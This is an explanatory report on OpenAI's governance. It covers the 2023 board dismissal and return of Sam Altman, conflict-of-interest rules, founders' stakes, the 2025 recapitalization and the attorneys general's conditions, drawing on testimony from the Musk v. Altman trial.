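Zilis told Altman and Brockman about her children with Musk only after a media outlet warned her it was about to report the story, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Boards rely mostly on leaders themselves to learn about their private interests, and formal procedures change this less than one might expect.

### How a board finds out

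A yearly questionnaire records the interests people remember and recognise as relevant, but misses those they acquire after completing it or choose to leave out.

Boards can also require leaders to disclose any interest in a particular deal before voting on it. Disclosure is easier at that point because the leader knows which company is involved, but the leader still has to recognise that an investment creates a conflict. Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, according to Business Today, so even an honest answer from memory could be incomplete.

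Some boards give the job to an audit committee, a small group of directors who oversee the accounts. The committee can compare leaders' declared holdings with a list of suppliers. It will usually miss undeclared holdings, because private companies in the United States rarely publish their shareholders' names.

Outside lawyers can interview staff and read company email. But boards usually hire them only after someone suspects a problem, and a law firm can't force a leader's family office to hand over its financial records.

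One advantage of a written questionnaire over informal trust is that if a leader signs a false answer, the board has proof of it and clear grounds for dismissal. If nobody asked, the leader can say that the subject never came up.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because its directors no longer trusted what he told them. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples. The four directors who dismissed him were Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

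McCauley said in a video deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026, that she had believed the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023, Local News Matters reported, she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

The directors could not settle their doubts about Altman by asking him, so they relied heavily on Sutskever. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that he had collected screenshots and written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed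 at the trial that he had written this, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

The memo is better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman did. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had also told Sutskever an allegation about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever did not check it with that executive, and he did not speak to several people whom the memo named as witnesses. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati also testified for the trial, so the jury could hear some of this from her. But where Sutskever knew of an episode only through Murati, his account does not independently corroborate hers.

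Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had gathered evidence for about a year. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, so the other directors probably had less time to check his conclusions than he had spent reaching them.

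### Complaints about money, safety and management

Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and she and others gave examples on quite different subjects.

According to Business Today's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's startup investments. Some of those who voted to remove him thought that without proper disclosures they could not judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

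It is unclear how much Altman's investments contributed to his removal. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the same Journal article, wrote that the board asked him to step down because of how little it knew about them. Business Today describes the investments as only one source of unease. The board's announcement did not mention them.

According to Meyer, Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures, so the directors could not tell how well the procedures worked. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through a review.

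David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, and that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. Schizer based his opinion on Molo's account of the facts, and the jury never decided whether that account was true.

The best-supported complaint is that management did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Zilis, who was also a director then, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis has close ties to Musk, but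 Toner gave a similar account. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so its managers may not have thought the launch was a matter for the board. If so, they failed to inform the directors but did not deceive them.

Other complaints were about how Altman managed people. Sutskever accused him in a memo of undermining executives and setting them against one another. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. A board could dismiss a chief executive for this even if it had no concerns about his investments or the company's safety work.

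Altman denied lying to the board. The Mendocino Voice reported that he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### The return and the outside review

The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, which raised questions about their own loyalties. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter, though he did not know which side had proposed it. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. A director should disclose even an indirect connection like this before the board discusses such a merger. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

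On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. He testified that he had insisted on a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. The departing directors had demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, The Verge's interview with Farrow, who had investigated the dismissal for The New Yorker.

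Altman and Taylor first told staff, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that all three directors would help oversee the review. But the committee consisted only of Taylor and Summers, and excluded D'Angelo, who had voted for Altman's dismissal. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December.

WilmerHale examined the dismissal, the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified itself. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews, a figure that OpenAI has not made more precise. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

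- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal.
- The board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The directors did not act out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told its investors, customers and partners.
- The board acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
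- The board acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

These findings clear Altman of less than they may appear to. They leave open whether he had been candid, and conduct that does not require dismissal may still justify it. The summary refers to "OpenAI's finances" but not to Altman's investments, which are a separate matter. Nor does it contradict Toner, since a director can distrust a chief executive's statements about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous.

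OpenAI did not release a full report, and there may not be one. Farrow said that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, whereas the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. Companies sometimes avoid written reports because opponents in a lawsuit might obtain them. But directors who join later must then rely on their colleagues' memories of the findings.

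Accounts also differ on who heard the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings only for the special committee, made up of Taylor and Summers.

Critics also doubt the committee's independence. Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman had helped install, and Altman was running the company again while WilmerHale interviewed its staff. OpenAI had already said that the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that former directors had cooperated. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to question the two men's independence, but felt too far removed to judge the investigation. Taylor also told reporters that the review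 had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The review would probably have omitted that finding if its only purpose had been to vindicate Altman.

### The rules of March 2024

When OpenAI published the summary, it also announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They had the boardroom experience that Sutskever thought their predecessors lacked. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

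OpenAI said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy but did not say how. It adopted governance guidelines, created more board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Of these measures, the hotline depends least on a leader's candour. Staff who are afraid to criticise a deal in an internal channel, as some were over Helion, could use it to report their concerns if they know about the leader's stake.

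The new board also set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts. OpenAI has not published the policy, the yearly disclosure form or the audit committee's recusal rules. The House committee has asked for the policy.

Taylor testified in May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor is well placed to describe what Altman has told the new board, but he did not serve on the old one. No director can confirm that a list of such ties is complete without some other way to check it.

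### Comparison with other conflict rules

The IRS offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy in its instructions for seeking tax exemption. The policy says leaders must disclose any financial interest in a company the charity is dealing or negotiating with. They may present a proposal to the board, but must then leave while the others discuss it and vote. The board considers alternatives, and its minutes record who disclosed an interest, who was present and how they voted.

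Federal ethics law is much stricter for senior executive branch officials. They must file public reports of their investments, and a criminal statute bars them from taking part in matters that would affect those investments unless they have a waiver or an exemption. The president and vice president must also file the reports, but the criminal statute does not cover them.

| | OpenAI's published rules | IRS sample policy | Senior US officials |
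|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly disclosure | A form with unpublished questions | A statement agreeing to follow the policy | Investments worth over $1,000, including those of spouses and dependent children |
| Who sees it | The audit committee oversees the process | The charity | Ethics officers and the public |
| Role in a conflicted matter | Not published | May present, then must leave | May not decide, recommend or advise |
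| Selling investments | No published requirement | No requirement | Sometimes required |
| Penalty for hiding an interest | Not published | Discipline by the board | Civil or criminal penalties |

OpenAI's yearly form may go further than the IRS sample policy, which does not ask leaders to list their investments. The sample would have let Altman pitch Helion to the board in 2022 if he disclosed his stake and then left the room. Without a waiver, a government official with a similar stake could not have recommended the company or helped negotiate a contract like Reddit's. The ban on officials also covers matters that affect an organisation on whose board they sit, so Altman's seat at Merge Labs would count even though he owns no shares in it.

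Federal rules would also have covered the 2017 family-office stake. Officials must generally list a private fund's holdings as well as their share of the fund, so Brockman would have had to name the companies in Altman's portfolio. He also could not have accepted the stake as extra pay for his work, because another criminal statute bars outsiders from supplementing most federal officials' salaries.

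These reports are more useful than a confidential form because they are public. An official can still lie, but journalists, competitors and former colleagues can compare the report with what they know, whereas OpenAI's audit committee has to find omissions without their help.

Applying all of this to a private company would be difficult. Shares in startups are hard to sell, and talented people might refuse a job that required them to give up their investments. Business Today notes that listed companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them in company shares instead, but Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI. Public reporting would be less of a burden than forced sales. OpenAI could publish its policy and a list of leaders' holdings in its suppliers, customers and takeover targets, and delay an entry while a deal was confidential.

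## Founders' shares and the charity's share of OpenAI

Greg Brockman's largest known financial interest is in OpenAI. Nobody can own part of a charity, but a charity can control a company that has other shareholders, and that company can pay its staff in shares. The charity's founders may receive shares too, as long as the shares are reasonable pay for their work. Anything beyond that can count as an excess benefit under federal tax law.

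Daniel Hemel, a law professor who testified for OpenAI, found for-profit subsidiaries at 92 of the 100 largest US charities, Local News Matters reported. Some subsidiaries were bigger than the charities that owned them. His example was the Pennsylvania trust that runs a school for underprivileged children and owns the $30 billion Hershey candy company. Hemel's survey is better evidence for OpenAI's structure than for the grants to its founders. Milton Hershey gave the trust his own shares, whereas Brockman received shares in a business that grew out of a charity.

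As with other insider pay, directors without a conflict of interest should approve a founder's share grant and compare it with pay elsewhere, so they need to know what else the founder earns. The grant also leaves less of the company for the charity, so the directors need to consider what the charity gets in return, which is usually the founder's future work. They can only judge this by what the shares are worth when they are granted.

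### Brockman's stake

Brockman paid nothing for his OpenAI stake, which is worth almost $30 billion and makes him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The stake is about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation that Newsday (2026) reported.

Accounts differ on when Brockman received his stake. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), he dates it to 2018, when he says there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. WIRED reported that he received it when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Both could be right if the founders agreed on the stakes before they announced the for-profit arm.

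The trial coverage does not establish who approved the grant, how large it was at first, or whether Brockman received more later. He was a director of the charity in both 2018 and 2019. The voting rule that OpenAI announced in March 2019 should have kept him out of any decision on his own stake, but a grant in 2018 would have predated the announcement.

An early investment gives a rough idea of what Brockman's stake was worth. Vinod Khosla's venture firm, which had invested by March 2019, put in $50 million at a $1 billion valuation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). At that price, 3.5% of OpenAI would have been worth $35 million. Brockman probably began with a larger percentage, because later share sales would have diluted it, so the grant may have been worth twice that or more. The cap on profits would have reduced its value somewhat.

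Khosla apologized to his own investors for how foolhardy the bet looked, which supports Brockman's account of the company's prospects. But shares in a company that can raise money at a $1 billion valuation are valuable, even if they are risky.

Other early employees did well too. Joshua Achiam, who joined as an intern in 2017 and is now OpenAI's chief futurist, admitted at the trial that his equity was worth more than $10 million. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, the most of any technology startup in history, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That average is a poor comparison for Brockman's stake, which he received when OpenAI was worth far less. It would be better to compare his stake with what other startups gave senior founders in 2018 or 2019. The comparison would also have to include the $10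 million stake in Altman's family office.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not donated $29 billion of his fortune to the nonprofit. A fiduciary duty does not oblige people to give away fair pay, however much it later grows, but Brockman faces a harder question about whether the original grant was fair.

Molo also raised Brockman's pledge, made in a 2015 email, to give OpenAI $100,000 to help attract other donors. Brockman testified, "I did not end up donating, that's true," according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026).

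### Altman's indirect interest

Sam Altman says he has no direct shares in OpenAI. In an interview recorded in September 2026, he described "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He said not taking stock had been a mistake, because people found the choice hard to understand and trusted him less for it.

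His original reason was that the board needed a majority of directors without a stake in the business. Under the 2019 rule, at most three of the eight directors could hold stakes at once, so by taking none he left room for other directors to do so.

In September 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (2024) quoted the chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that the directors had discussed giving Altman equity but had made no decision and discussed no specific figures. Jody Thelander, who runs a firm that collects data on private companies' pay, told Fortune (2024) that a rumoured 7% stake would be in line with what people in similar positions get.

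At the $157 billion valuation OpenAI reached that year, 7% would have been worth $11 billion. A percentage that is normal at a young startup can be worth an enormous amount at a company of that size. The directors would have had to ask what the charity gained by paying $11 billion to a chief executive already doing the job for a salary of about $76,000. Altman's comments in 2026 imply that he received no such grant.

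The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo challenged Altman for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning the Y Combinator interest. Altman's answer was incomplete, but the interest was apparently public. According to Rude Vulture, a little-known website, a witness recalled that OpenAI's website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember".

### The division of October 2025

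At the recapitalization, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the company was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI reported that employees and investors together held 47%, and The National Law Review put current and former employees' share at about 26%.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
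| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees | About 26% | $130 billion |
| Other investors | About 21% | $105 billion |

So employees received about as much of the company as the charity that controls it.

The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but did not give the formula.

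The warrant partly replaces the charity's old claim to profits above the caps. Both pay out only if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful, but the old claim would have given the charity every dollar above the caps, whereas the warrant only increases its percentage stake in OpenAI.

In its tax return for 2025, the Foundation valued its interests at about $167 billion at year-end. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) splits this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

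The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end holdings. At year-end, it had owned the shares for only two months. Taylor had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The charity can't use shares in a private company to fund research until it sells some of them, borrows against them or receives dividends.

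### Why the figures differ

Published figures for the value of the charity's stake range from $100 billion to more than $200 billion. Most refer to different dates or count different things.

| Date | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $100 billion | OpenAI's forecast before the recapitalization |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | The Foundation's 26%, without the warrant |
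| December 2025 | $140.2 billion | The shares alone, in the tax return |
| December 2025 | About $167 billion | The shares and the rights to more |
| May 2026 | Over $150 billion, or about $200 billion | Figures that witnesses and lawyers used at the trial |

OpenAI's value rose quickly over these months. In March 2026 investors bought shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, but the Foundation's percentage had probably fallen by then, because selling new shares to investors reduces existing shareholders' percentages. A stake worth exactly $200 billion would be 23.5% of the company.

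Dilution need not cost the charity anything if new investors pay a fair price, because the company then has more cash, but it does cost the charity money if the company gives shares away. OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). If OpenAI issued new shares to do this and received nothing in return, a 26% stake would shrink to 24.7% and lose about $11 billion in value.

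A company's headline valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. New investors often receive extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company fails, so older shares may be worth less than the valuation implies.

Some differences in the reported stakes are mistakes. Luciano-Adams, in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, gives the Foundation 27% and Microsoft 26%, the reverse of OpenAI's own figures.

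### Whether the charity got a fair price

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that, in his opinion, OpenAI's nonprofit twice gave up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. The first time was in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and improved its financial stake in OpenAI. The second was the 2025 recapitalization, which restructured that stake and, he said, expanded Microsoft's claim to future revenue if OpenAI achieves AGI.

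Schizer relied on Molo's account of the facts, as he did in his testimony on the safety review. He had never testified as an expert before. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his total fee at $300,000 to $375,000. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's board must do.

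That answer defends half of Schizer's opinion. He can criticise a board for failing to get a valuation without producing one himself, but he needs some idea of the amount to say that the charity gave up significant value. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, attacked this weakness, saying that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them.

Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job.

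Altman and Brockman made arguments similar to Jackson's. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports Altman's testimony that nothing else he could have done would have put $200 billion into a nonprofit. Brockman said the charity's wealth came from years of work after Musk left. Based on the figures given at trial, the charity's stake is five to seven times as large as Brockman's.

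Coates added that the nonprofit would own more of the business if OpenAI had refused outside investment, but the business would be much smaller. *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) paraphrases him as saying he would rather have 30% of $200 billion than "a much larger share of a much smaller pie".

Suppose a charity owns 60% of a company and has to decide whether to let in new investors. The figures below are invented.

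| Choice | Later value of the company | Charity's share | Value of charity's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outside money | $150 billion | 60% | $90 billion |
| Accept the investors' offer | $500 billion | 40% | $200 billion |
| Negotiate terms that the investors would also have accepted | $500 billion | 50% | $250 billion |

On these figures, Coates would be right that the charity gained $110 billion, because he compared outside investment with no outside investment. Schizer complained that the board might have negotiated harder. By that comparison, the charity would have lost $50 billion by accepting the offer, though it would still be one of the richest charities in the world.

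The same applies to OpenAI's real figures. If a fair division in 2025 would have given the Foundation 30% instead of 26%, the four-point difference would be worth about $34 billion at the 2026 valuation, more than Brockman's entire stake. Nobody has shown that 30% would have been fair, but the size of the Foundation's holding doesn't rule it out.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could have lost the $10 billion it invested, and that it negotiated the best deal it could get because its responsibility was to its own shareholders (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In return for its investments, Microsoft received technical know-how, an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, payments for its cloud services, a share of profits and a return on its equity. The charity needed someone to bargain equally hard for it, but Brockman, who was still a director in 2023, was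 badly placed to do so because he owned part of the business.

The charity had better safeguards in 2025. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's board and that the directors approved the terms unanimously. Brockman was no longer on the board. But OpenAI's public account omits the advisers' valuation of the profits above the caps, the main thing the charity gave up.

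Khosla's investment shows why that valuation matters. His firm paid $50 million for about 5% of the company, and its return was capped at 100 times that amount, or $5 billion. If later share sales had reduced the stake to 1%, it would be worth about $8.5 billion in ordinary shares at the 2026 valuation. Under the old rules, the $3.5 billion above the cap would have belonged to the charity. Who keeps it now depends on how many ordinary shares OpenAI gave for each capped interest, a rate that is not in OpenAI's description of the deal.

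If Brockman's cap was also 100 times the starting value, his original stake could have reached $30 billion under the old rules only if it was worth at least $300 million when he received it. At Khosla's price, $300 million would have been 30% of the company, nearly three times the share Brockman had proposed for himself in 2017. He may have had a different cap or received more equity later. Otherwise, some of his $30 billion comes from the removal of the caps.

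Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for the defence, reported that the expert alleged wrongful gains of $79 billion to $135 billion. These figures estimated what OpenAI and Microsoft had supposedly gained from Musk's donations, not what the charity should have received for its rights in 2023 or 2025. The expert had testified for only an hour when the verdict arrived, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

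### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's private journal to argue that Brockman had wanted to get rich from OpenAI. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Luciano-Adams reports that he wrote this six days after telling Musk he wanted to keep raising money for the nonprofit.

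Brockman testified that the question was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan". He said he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or part ways with him, and would have been happy with either.

The entry is still evidence that he was thinking about a personal fortune before he had any shares. The 11.01% share he proposed that month would have made him a billionaire once the company was worth about $9 billion, so he could at least imagine OpenAI reaching that value. This seems at odds with his testimony that there was no sign of financial success in 2018, though he may have hoped for a fortune without expecting one. Musk had also wanted shares, and had sought a majority.

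Other entries concern the founders' honesty. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". After he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". Lichtenberg quotes Sam Brunson, a specialist in nonprofit law, who doubted that this was fraud without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

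In another entry Brockman considered making OpenAI a B-corp, a for-profit company with a social purpose, without Musk. He wrote that this would "steal the nonprofit" and be "pretty morally bankrupt". He told the court that he meant voting Musk off the board. That explanation is incomplete, because the entry also mentions changing the kind of organisation OpenAI was. But the entry shows him considering whether the plan was right, which suggests that greed was not his only motive.

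Brockman complained that Musk's lawyers had "cherrypicked" the journal entries. People also use journals to vent and to try out ideas they later reject. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no document had yet proved conclusive.

Even a clear motive would not show whether the grant was fair, because a careful board can give a reasonable stake to a director who wants to be a billionaire. Brockman's motive would matter more if it had led him to mislead or pressure the people who approved his shares, but the entries Musk's lawyers used date from before he received the shares.

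## Overlapping boards and the attorneys general's conditions

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it through a separate class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove the Group's directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire stake and still choose the board. Both writers belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring. The Foundation also keeps its right to appoint directors if the Group issues new ordinary shares, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company.

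### What could end the Foundation's control

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (27 October 2025) says the Foundation keeps control as long as it holds the Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares, so investors can't buy control without the board's consent.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. Giving up the Class N shares is not on the list of events that require notice, though it would probably count as a change of control.

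Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If the Foundation opposed a removal with 26% of the votes, the removal would need about 90% of the other votes. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds of all votes would be enough. Selling would therefore leave its directors less protected, although the Foundation would still choose their replacements.

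Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Bylaws from October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the Group's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), published by the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites an analysis by Musk's expert David Schizer. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Group now has eight non-employee directors, so six would have to agree to dismiss Sam Altman and three could block it. The new threshold would not have protected him in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted to dismiss him.

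### Serving on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says it chose this overlap to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success aligned. Under Delaware law, people who serve on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owe undiluted loyalty to each company, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983).

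The two loyalties can conflict when the Foundation considers selling shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that EyesOnOpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify, because a fall in AI valuations could wipe out much of its wealth. But a company preparing to go public may not want its largest charitable shareholder to sell. A director on both boards would have to advise the Foundation on whether to sell while trying to protect the Group's share price.

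Recusal does little when nearly every director has the same conflict. If all nine shared directors withdrew from a decision, only two would remain, just enough for the disinterested committee that Delaware's conflict statute would then require. Until September 2026, the Foundation had only one director who did not also sit on the Group's board.

Not For Private Gain warned that if most directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless" as a check. The Class N shares would then mostly protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit partly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

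When nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California took a different approach and had them put their charitable assets into new foundations with separate boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's two organisations are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The health foundations were independent, but they did not control the insurers. OpenAI could have combined independence with control by giving the Class N shares to a charity whose directors had no seats on the company's board.

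### What each duty allows

A charity's directors must put its mission first. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Delaware's statute doesn't set how much weight each should get. It protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

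Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argued that Twitter's directors could not have turned Musk down even if they thought him the wrong owner, because he offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But they can also use that freedom to choose profit over the public benefit. *Not for Private Gain* warned in May 2025 that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter changed the default rules.

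The charter does change those rules for safety and security issues, on which the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Since the recapitalization, directors no longer have to put the mission first in decisions on matters such as lobbying or pricing, unless those decisions also raise a safety or security issue. The agreements do not define "safety and security", except to include everything the Foundation's safety committee does in that role.

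Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, and its staff discover that it sometimes helps users break into computer networks. Three more months of work would probably fix the problem but cost the company $4 billion in profit.

| Who decides | What they may weigh | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of an ordinary company | The $4 billion against lawsuits, fines and lost customers | Delay if it serves shareholders in the long run |
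| Directors of a public benefit corporation | The $4 billion, the harm to victims and the public benefit | Either, if they are informed and disinterested |
| OpenAI Group's directors, under the safety rule | Which choice better serves the mission | Either, but not in order to save shareholders $4 billion |
| The Foundation's directors | Which choice better serves the mission | Require a delay, through the safety committee |

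The Foundation would bear about $1 billion of the loss through its 26% stake, leaving it less to spend on charitable work. The rule appears to stop the Group's directors from counting that loss because the Foundation is a stockholder, though the Foundation's directors might argue that the money also serves the mission. Not For Private Gain raised a related concern that the Foundation's warrant, which rewards only very rapid growth, could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly.

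Directors who want to release the model could still justify the release under the mission, for example by arguing that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead or would keep a useful medical tool from patients. The rule excludes one argument but does not decide the outcome, so outsiders can check compliance only if they know the directors' reasons. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require the safety committee to document its reasons for important decisions.

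### The conditions, clause by clause

Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal and issued its Statement of No Objection the day after California's agreement. The two states' conditions are nearly identical. In the table, the paragraph numbers refer first to California's agreement and then to Delaware's statement. The last column shows how Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026.

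| What OpenAI agreed to | Paragraphs | Critics' grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | 1 / none | Compliant |
| Let the Foundation appoint and remove the Group's directors | 2 / 1 | Compliant |
| Give both organisations the same mission, and publish the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles | 3–4 / 2–3 | Compliant |
| Hold the Foundation's directors to duties of loyalty and care in support of the mission | 5 / 4 | Presumed compliant |
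| Use the Foundation's charitable assets for its stated purpose | 6 / none | Presumed compliant |
| Get the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes for directors, with some exceptions | 7 / 5 | Presumed compliant |
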